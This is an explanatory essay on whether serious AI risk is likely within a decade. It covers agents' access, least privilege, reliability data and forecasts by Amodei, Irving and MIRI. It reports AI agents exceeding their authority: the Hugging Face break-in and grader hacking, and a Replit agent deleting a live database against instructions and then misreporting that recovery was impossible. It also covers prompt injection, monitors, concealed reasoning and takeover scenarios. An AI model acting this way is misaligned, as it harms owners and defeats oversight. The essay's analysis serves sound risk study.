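# Is serious risk from AI likely within the next decade, and is that a reason for alignment research?

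## What the question asks and the terms it uses

The debate over serious risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether AI systems could cause harm on a very large scale, through their own behaviour or through people's use of them, and how soon. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported for the Associated Press that in the autumn of 2026 there was still no widely accepted estimate of when an AI catastrophe might come and no consensus on how likely one is. Within about a week that September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but conceded that some regulation was necessary.

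The worry is much older than the technology. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he raised the idea only once, in a piece published after his death. Around 1960 another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. The best-known modern version is a sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. O'Brien, also of the Associated Press, listed OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among hundreds of signers, and Amodei signed too.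 The sentence includes no date or probability, which may be why people with different expectations could all sign it. Romo (2023) reported for NPR that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued at the time that societies can address extinction risk and present harms, such as misinformation and cyberattacks, at once.

"The next decade" means the years up to about the end of 2036. "Likely" is harder to define. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, defines a risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how bad it would be. So a risk can be serious even if the harm is unlikely. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 5% can consistently call the catastrophe unlikely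 and the risk serious.

### How much harm counts as serious

People in this debate use at least three thresholds of harm and often don't say which one they have in mind.

The lowest is damage on the scale of a very bad disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite that framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the definition may not last. The company also uses a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, which covers the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and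 Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, also uses the phrase "severe harm" but sets a far higher threshold, incidents that significantly harm humanity as a whole.

The next category is catastrophe on the scale of a society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population, with recovery still possible, and gives the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical cases. The 10% must mean people affected rather than killed, because the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, less than a tenth of humanity at the time. A cyberattack that cripples a country's financial system could also meet this definition.

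The highest threshold is human extinction. Grey and Segerie include it in a wider class of "existential" risks, those from which humanity never recovers. This class also includes futures in which everyone is alive but no human is in charge. *Catastrophic risk* is a general term for everything from society-scale harm up to extinction.

An extinction is also a society-scale catastrophe, and any society-scale catastrophe also does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so over the same period the probability can only stay level or fall as the threshold rises. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, while Amodei, also at Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". One person could hold both views, so the higher figure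 doesn't show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger. Things can go really, really badly without anyone going extinct, and Amodei's figure, as Axios gives it, has no date attached.

Conversely, someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still expect an AI-assisted cyberattack that costs $200 billion, and may consider that serious.

### Agents, delegation and access

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. For a small firm with unpaid bills, a chatbot can draft an email to a supplier, while an agent can open the mailbox, find the bills, check them against the accounts, pay them and file the receipts.

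*Delegation* means giving an AI system a task to complete without a person approving each step. For example, an owner delegates by typing "deal with this month's bills" and going home, but the AI system is only assisting if the owner clicks "approve" on every payment.

*Access rights* are the permissions that let a system read, change, send or spend things on someone's behalf. The bill-paying agent needs to read invoices and send payments, but it probably doesn't need to see staff medical records or open new bank accounts. Under a security rule called *least privilege*, each user or program gets only the access its task needs, so the agent would get neither of those last two permissions.

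Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's access from its permissions. Access is the set of channels and resources through which the system can affect the world, while permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions. An agent can have access that it has no permission to use. For example, if an agent is allowed to read a mailbox whose owner once emailed a colleague the bank password, it can log in to the bank as the owner, although nobody authorised that. Bengio and colleagues add a third factor, criticality, meaning how important the systems are that the agent touches. The same mistake does more harm in an energy grid than in a small firm's accounts.

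### Mistakes, misalignment and misuse

*Alignment* is how far an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. Alignment research tries to produce and check that match. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Saying that a system has "aims" need not imply that it is conscious, because the word can describe what its behaviour steers towards.

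The bill-paying agent can go wrong in three quite different ways:

- It pays the wrong supplier because two of them have nearly the same name. This is a mistake.
- Its training rewarded closing as many bills as possible, so it marks disputed bills as settled, against instructions it has read and can repeat back. This is misalignment.
- A bookkeeper tells it to pay invoices that the bookkeeper made up. This is misuse, and the agent may be working exactly as its developer designed it.

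Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the AI knows. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If it had known and overloaded the line anyway, against the developer's intent, they would call it misaligned. They say they use "know" very broadly, to include even a bias a model has picked up in training.

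Misalignment of this kind doesn't require anyone to build a malicious machine. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted all its training but was wrong. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers more correct. The training target was flawed because people's approval was only a stand-in for the truth. Neither case did any damage, but a more recent one did. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that in July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although no one had told them to target it. OpenAI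 counts this as misaligned activity.

The sorting matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to handle most mistakes. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because human error very rarely causes harm on that scale. That is a fair starting point, but it is less reassuring if thousands of copies of one system make the same mistake on the same day. For misuse, they would keep dangerous abilities away from people with bad intentions. For misalignment, they would train the system better and, in case that fails, monitor it and restrict its access as a firm would with an untrusted employee.

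An aligned system can still be dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future, generally intelligent AI agents pose catastrophic risks if misaligned, and that aligned ones create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the misuse risk. The intuition is that a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a bad user wants. If they are right, the case for alignment research depends on what kind of harm to expect, as well as when.

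Real cases can fall between these categories. An outsider might hide instructions in a fake invoice so that the agent sends money to the outsider's account when it reads the invoice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The outsider meant harm, but the user did nothing wrong and the system had no unintended aim of its own. Shah and colleagues also distinguish *structural* risks, which are harms that arise from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented.

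### Four conditions for serious harm

For an AI system to do serious harm through misalignment, four things have to happen:

1. Capability: AI becomes able to do damage on the scale in question.
2. Access: people give it enough access to do that damage, or it gains the access by itself.
3. Conflict: it acts against the intentions of its developers and users.
4. Failed correction: people do not notice and stop it in time.

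Bengio and colleagues use a similar scheme for loss of control. Their three factors are an AI's capability, its propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They attribute experts' disagreement to different expectations about these three factors. Treating correction separately makes it easier to see where people disagree.

The chance of harm is then a product, in which the bar "|" means "given that":

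P(harm) = P(capability) × P(access | capability) × P(conflict | capability, access) × P(failed correction | the other three)

Modest differences in estimates compound quickly. In an invented example, someone who gives each factor 80% arrives at 41%, and someone who gives each factor 50% arrives at about 6%, though neither holds an extreme opinion on any one factor.

Multiplying intuitive estimates of the four factors as if they were independent will usually give too low an answer. A more capable system is more useful and so gets more access, and it is also better able to take access nobody gave it and to evade correction. Only one system has to meet the conditions, and many organisations run many agents. Whether people stop a system "in time" also depends on the threshold, since they might stop it after it has done $300 billion of damage but years before it could threaten a society.

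*Loss of control* means that people permanently lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Writers use this term even more loosely than "severe harm". Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) sets a much lower bar, applying the phrase "loss of control incidents" to the events of July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively hand over control, with no AI system working to take it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if an AI system wrecks the payment network, nobody controls payments any more, even though the system has not taken them over.

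Based on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities necessary under the strict definition. AI has advanced a long way since then, but the Singapore Consensus of August 2026 still describes the evidence as concerning component capabilities rather than an ability to cause full loss of control.

The main sides in the dispute are made up of people who doubt different conditions, and those who expect serious risk within a few years doubt none. They think that capability is close, that AI will get the access because of commercial pressure, and that nobody yet knows how to rule out conflict or guarantee correction.

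Those who see AI as a normal technology mostly doubt that AI systems will get the necessary access or that correction will fail. They think firms adopt new tools slowly, hand over authority gradually, and catch problems with the same kinds of safeguards they use elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* gives a fair account of related arguments, though the organisation urges people to work on the problem. One is that researchers may be able to deal with problems as they appear if progress is gradual. Another is that several powerful AI systems under separate control might keep one another in check.

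Some people who think the danger is remote doubt that AI will become capable enough soon, because they expect missing insights or bottlenecks to hold it back for a long time. Others accept that it will become capable but doubt that it will come into conflict with people. AI systems may turn out to be easy to steer, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and their makers have strong reasons to want them safe. People who think the danger comes from human misuse see no protection in an AI system that follows instructions perfectly, because it would follow harmful instructions too.

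## Why handing over tasks and access raises risk

Of the four conditions for serious harm, people control access most directly, because someone usually grants an agent its permissions. According to the argument from delegation, people will keep granting more access for ordinary commercial reasons, even if nobody is reckless. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes this as "ordinary engineering delegation, not a science-fiction scenario". One of its examples is an agent that helps run a supercomputer and is allowed to restart a service.

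### How access widens and checking thins

The bill-paying agent can't pay bills without some way to send money. An agent with no permissions would be very safe but useless. Anthropic calls this the core tension with agents, because they need to work autonomously to be useful, but people need to keep meaningful control over them for them to be secure.

Longer tasks also leave more choices to the agent. An owner who asks for one payment to one supplier has already made nearly every decision, but one who types "deal with this month's bills" leaves the agent to decide which invoices look genuine and what to do about the disputed one. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions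 about how to do it. Each instruction set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Leaving the "how" to the agent can be risky, because deleting a database, for example, is usually a decision about how to do a task.

Checking every step an agent takes is an obvious precaution, but it uses up the time that delegation saves. If a task would take a person an hour, and the agent needs 100 actions that each take 30 seconds to review, reviewing takes 50 minutes and the person saves only 10. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

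So people check the AI's actions less, or check them badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people probably do better when guarding their own work, but boredom probably affects them too.

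Developers also give AI systems more access because the systems work well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says that a year earlier the company would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage grows as capabilities and access expand. Developers can still decide against a release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it judged the potential damage from its Claude Mythos Preview model too high, though it expects models of similar ability to become suitable for wider release as defences improve.

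Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with a classifier, a model that screens each action and sorts it as safe or risky. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, since the classifier lets customers leave Claude running for longer, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very wide. Reducing human checking therefore doesn't necessarily make checking weaker, but it does make a great many sessions depend on one classifier, and a command that gets past it in one firm may well get past it in others.

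### Speed, chains and copies

Firms have always delegated work to employees, some of whom are careless or dishonest. AI agents differ from human employees in ways that can make the same error more harmful.

Giving AI agents tasks and access raises risk partly because they act quickly. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that a coding agent destroyed a company's data in nine seconds. When an agent acts that quickly, a supervisor who gets an alert can only investigate afterward.

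Agents also pass work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), considers a chain in which agent A hands a task to B, and B hands part of it to C. A may be unable to monitor C, and B may not disclose that C exists. The paper also applies an idea from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If each agent complies with anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter, a slight misreading can get worse as it passes down the chain. For example, "sort out the disputed bills" could become "clear the list of disputed bills" and then "delete these records".

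Risk also rises because thousands of agents may run on the same model and share its flaws, whereas human workers have different bad habits. Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an alignment failure in a widely deployed model reaches every agent built on it, and that a single bad update could cause failures across financial systems or infrastructure at once. Stein adds that structural harms of this sort remain mostly theoretical.

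### Why least privilege erodes

The standard defence is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This defence doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If an agent can't delete records, then a bug, a hijacker or a misaligned goal can't make it delete them.

Limiting an agent's access to what its job requires is harder in practice. Microsoft described a typical case in July 2026. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. This access is already too broad, and every later change builds on it. When the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the agent also needs write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended.

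Microsoft gives other everyday examples. A team grants an administrator role to unblock a pilot project and never narrows it afterwards. Temporary access becomes permanent because it has no expiry date. Permissions can also combine in ways that add risk. An agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository may look low-risk in each system, but it can connect information across all of them, and nobody has authorised everything the combined access lets it do.

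Narrow access also takes continual work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, sealed-off environments for running an agent, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. People tend to grant broad access because narrow access blocks tasks and irritates colleagues every week, while the drawbacks of broad access stay hidden until something goes wrong.

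When people ask AI agents to set up permissions, the agents can grant more access than requested. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

### How much access and autonomy agents have

Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only let an agent read or analyse information, while "action" tools let it change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Action tools' share of total use rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. Using them is roughly the opposite of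 least privilege, since a tool that can click on anything is hard to restrict to one task.

These figures are based on downloads, and Stein couldn't observe what agents did with the tools. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, and most action tools support medium-stakes work like editing files. But financial transactions are growing fast. Agents are also helping to write the tools. The share of new tool servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

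Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the typical stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. New users let Claude run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise Claude, but do so by watching and stepping in. That seems plausible for most coding, but this kind of supervision is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

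Among customers who build their own products on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so agents had less supervision on tasks that required more decisions. More reassuringly, about 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Anthropic had Claude make these classifications from partial context and warns that Claude tends to overestimate human involvement. The data also predate August 2026, when Anthropic made the automated check the default for many Claude Code users.

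Surveys of companies are more worrying. Only 8% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure this.

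These numbers deserve some suspicion. The security vendor Cequence commissioned the survey of 202 leaders, and another vendor, Zenity, commissioned Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which describes agents as often exceeding their permissions in routine work. Both companies benefit if customers worry. The 8% figure also doesn't mean that the other 92% have seen a violation, let alone a harmful one, because some of them may not know whether one has occurred. The surveys are better evidence that firms don't know what their agents can access than that the agents are doing damage.

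### An illustrative calculation

In the argument so far, agents go wrong less often, but they do more and have wider access. Whether overall risk rises or falls depends on the size of these changes, and the numbers used here are invented.

Suppose 10,000 agents each take 50 consequential actions a day, and one action in 100,000 goes beyond the agent's authority. The expected number of unauthorised actions is

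agents × actions per agent × rate = 10,000 × 50 × 1/100,000 = 5 a day.

Now suppose developers make the agents ten times more reliable, so the rate falls to one in a million. Partly because the agents are so much better, people use them twenty times as much, for 10 million actions a day. The agents then take 10 unauthorised actions a day, twice as many as before. The total falls only if reliability improves faster than use grows.

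How much harm those actions do depends on what the agents can reach. The harm per action in this table is invented as well.

| What the agents can do | Average harm per unauthorised action | Daily harm at 5 a day | Daily harm at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one shared folder | $10 | $50 | $100 |
| Edit a team's files | $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Change a live customer database | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

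If the improved agents keep the same access, daily harm doubles. But if their good record persuades owners to let them work on live databases instead of a team's files, daily harm rises two-hundredfold, from $5,000 to $1 million, even though each action is ten times less likely to go wrong.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Five failures a day is 1,825 a year. If these are unrelated errors at different firms, each firm can clean up its own. The same number would be far worse if one shared flaw caused them all on the same afternoon, because everyone would need the same help at once.

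In the example, people get twenty times as much work done with twice as many errors. Most businesses would accept that trade-off, and for ordinary losses they'd be right to, as long as access stays the same. The total matters more when a single failure could be intolerable, because enough attempts can make even a very rare failure likely. Nothing in the table is that severe. Even $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year, far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. For everyday errors to grow into a catastrophe, agents would need to have access to much more critical systems, fail together, or work around people's attempts to stop them.

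### The Replit deletion and the evidence on reliability

In July 2025, for example, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he was able to recover it.

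When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an explanation that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence about the cause, since the agent had just been wrong about the recovery. It seems clearer that the freeze was an instruction with no technical block to enforce it, so the agent still had access to the database and only its own behaviour could keep it from using that access.

The harm stayed small because the data were recoverable and belonged to one business. The same kind of failure does more damage elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of work on a finished season.

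*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better models stop doing this. The Princeton group, which includes Arvind Narayanan, gave two sets of tasks to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set was general assistant work, such as finding things on the web and handling files. The other simulated an airline's customer service, where agents could issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

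Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate isn't enough. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency score on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the owner at least knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

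AI agents' abilities improved rapidly over 24 months, but their overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could do a task often did not do it consistently, and many remained sensitive to how the user phrased the request. But the newer models' stated confidence matched their results more closely, and they broke the customer-service rules much less often. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, but a few were severe.

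Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They keep this score out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1%. They also argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable when it works without review.

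The customer-service results cover only 26 tasks, and models released since mid-2026 may do better. The drop in violations supports the falling error rate, the hopeful part of the calculation above. The inconsistency is more worrying for anyone deciding whether to widen access, because it makes an agent's good behaviour in a trial a poor guide to what it will do many runs later.

### Does ordinary access control solve the problem?

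After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating its customers' development databases from their live ones. Tom's Hardware reported that its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the change would "prevent this categorically". Masad is probably right about that particular error, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however badly it behaves. This is the best argument that the whole matter is a familiar security problem, and that firms already know how to fix it but have been slow to do so.

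If every firm controlled its agents' access well and kept backups, many of today's incidents would probably not happen, or would matter much less. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity with a named human owner, assigning roles task by task, requiring extra approval for deletions and exports, and letting higher privileges expire when the job ends. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent handing work to another agent should pass on only the permissions that the smaller job needs. Backups make some mistakes reversible.

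Limiting an agent's access works less well when the task itself needs broad access. A permission system checks whether the agent may take a certain kind of action, but it generally can't check whether the owner would want that action in this case. Suppose an agent that pays bills can send up to $5,000 at a time to suppliers on an approved list. It can still pay the wrong supplier on the list $4,900, and do it forty times. The owner could lower the limit or approve each payment, but that would bring back the checking that the agent was supposed to save.

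An agent that repairs a company's servers is a harder case. It has to restart services, change settings and delete files. Without permission to delete anything, it can't clear a full disk. Microsoft's extra approvals make sense when dangerous steps are rare. But if most steps are dangerous, someone has to approve them all day, and the experiment with the 1,053 testers suggests that person would do it badly.

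Companies already give people this kind of access. System administrators could wreck most firms in an afternoon but hardly ever do. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues that this is partly because people know their own future depends on what they do now, which steadies their behaviour before anything goes wrong. When an AI agent causes damage, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Its developers can retrain the next version, but that doesn't undo the damage to the firm whose servers the agent was repairing. Access control can limit how far the damage from such a task spreads, but within those limits, safety depends on whether the agent uses its access as the owner intended.

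## The view that serious risk is at most a few years away

Some people who build or test AI systems for a living think nobody knows how to make sure those systems use their access as intended, and that this could lead to disaster within a few years. They disagree about how big the disaster would be. Dario Amodei fears hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, perhaps in 2027. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks everyone may die. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, gives no date but thinks everyone will almost certainly die if companies use today's methods to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

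### A swarm that takes over the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments in 2026 persuaded him that AI companies, including Anthropic, have to slow down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems have become good at building the next generation of AI systems, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

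The incident hurt nobody and cost very little. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

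*Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Amodei's claim on 12 September as a warning about "as little as six months". That is the early end of his range, about March to September 2027. He was also describing what a swarm could do by then, which is a weaker claim than predicting that one will do it.

In the July incident, the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and took access that nobody had given them, which already met two of the four conditions for serious harm on a small scale. They lacked the capability to do much damage, but AI companies are working hard to increase capability. The harm from the botnet Amodei describes would reach OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" but fall far short of extinction, so he could be right about it even if extinction is very unlikely.

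A swarm could do this much damage without any real chance of keeping control. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, points out that the usual takeover stories involve an AI system that could plausibly win, which puts the danger off until AI is extremely capable. But AI abilities are uneven, and a system may be excellent at hacking, where it is easy to check whether an attempt worked, yet poor at judging whether a larger plan makes sense. Taylor argues that such a system could carry out dangerous steps competently as part of a hopeless plan. A botnet that defenders dismantle after a week could still keep hospitals and payment networks offline until then. Taylor supports this with three imagined scenarios, which show that such harm is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is.

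Amodei also has a large financial stake in how people see AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. A warning that AI will soon be overwhelmingly powerful can also attract investors and customers, and a slowdown may benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and objects mainly to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's interests are a good reason to look for evidence from outside Anthropic, but they don't make either premise false. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had reached a similar conclusion six days earlier in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expects the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement and thinks that no company has solved alignment well enough to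 keep going at full speed for much longer. But OpenAI has much the same commercial interests as Anthropic, so his view is only partly independent support.

Amodei doesn't think disaster is the likely result. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe. Amodei thinks developers and governments can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large.

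### What it would take to kill everyone

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. This isn't quite a forecast of extinction by 2036, because people could make the decisive mistakes by then and die of them later. Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and for the British government, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment non-profit.

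Irving's 50% reflects several basic disagreements about AI that are still open, and that Irving expects to stay open until it is too late to change course. Irving doesn't claim that the figure is precise. Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. Irving's reasons matter more than the number, and someone who said 30% for the same reasons would hardly be disagreeing with Irving. Those reasons concern both what AI systems will be able to do and what they will be inclined to do.

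On capability, Irving thinks that an AI system could kill everyone with just four types of skill, which *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary from Newsroom America, lists:

- hacking, to take over computer systems and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf
- concealing its thoughts from people, which Irving says is increasingly common in the most capable models
- planning and coordination between agents, to multiply what each can do

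Irving says hacking, coordination and concealment are very close to skills that AI companies train for on purpose. The link is clear for hacking and coordination, since a good coding agent has to understand security flaws and work with other agents. Companies have much less reason to want concealment, but models may acquire it along with other abilities. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.

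To kill people, an AI system with all four skills would still need something like a weapon or an engineered disease, and would have to trick or pay people to make it, or take over machines that could. It isn't hard to imagine such a system becoming very difficult to stop, but the argument is weakest on the several further steps from there to human extinction.

The system would also need to be inclined to do such a thing. Irving discussed this in June 2026 with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours. The leading companies all plan to train AI systems to have a good character, use AI systems to help supervise others, and monitor them all closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but all the evidence for it comes from systems that are still worse than people in important ways, and Irving expects a "phase shift" when systems become better than their supervisors.

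Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers trained it mostly to answer factual questions and to avoid racist statements, and it did fairly well at both. Then they trained it on some poetry. It still avoided racism when it answered questions, but it would readily write racist poems, because the good behaviour hadn't carried over to the new task. Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and Irving accepts that better models probably generalise better, but doesn't think anyone should bet so much on that.

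The bad motive needn't be a wish to harm people. Irving compares a superintelligent system to US president Lyndon Johnson, who probably did want to do some good but thought he had to gather a lot of power on the way. As Senate majority leader, Johnson could choose when to hold a vote, so he waited until enough of his opponents had gone out for a snack. Nobody else was as good at this kind of manoeuvre. Irving finds some hope in the story, because an equally skilled rival could have pointed out the trick and got the rule changed. If one AI system can expose another's tricks in this way, people might be able to supervise systems cleverer than they are.

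Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this since they worked together at OpenAI, around 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought then that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving now thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, though it might take 10 to 20. If an experiment produces a weak model, its developers notice and try again, but they may not get another chance after a bad enough alignment failure.

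### Whether current methods could make superintelligence safe

MIRI is much more pessimistic than Irving. In *The Problem* (2024), its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The argument has three main steps.

This view starts from the claim that AI won't stay at human level for long. Within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest human professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI system ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips.

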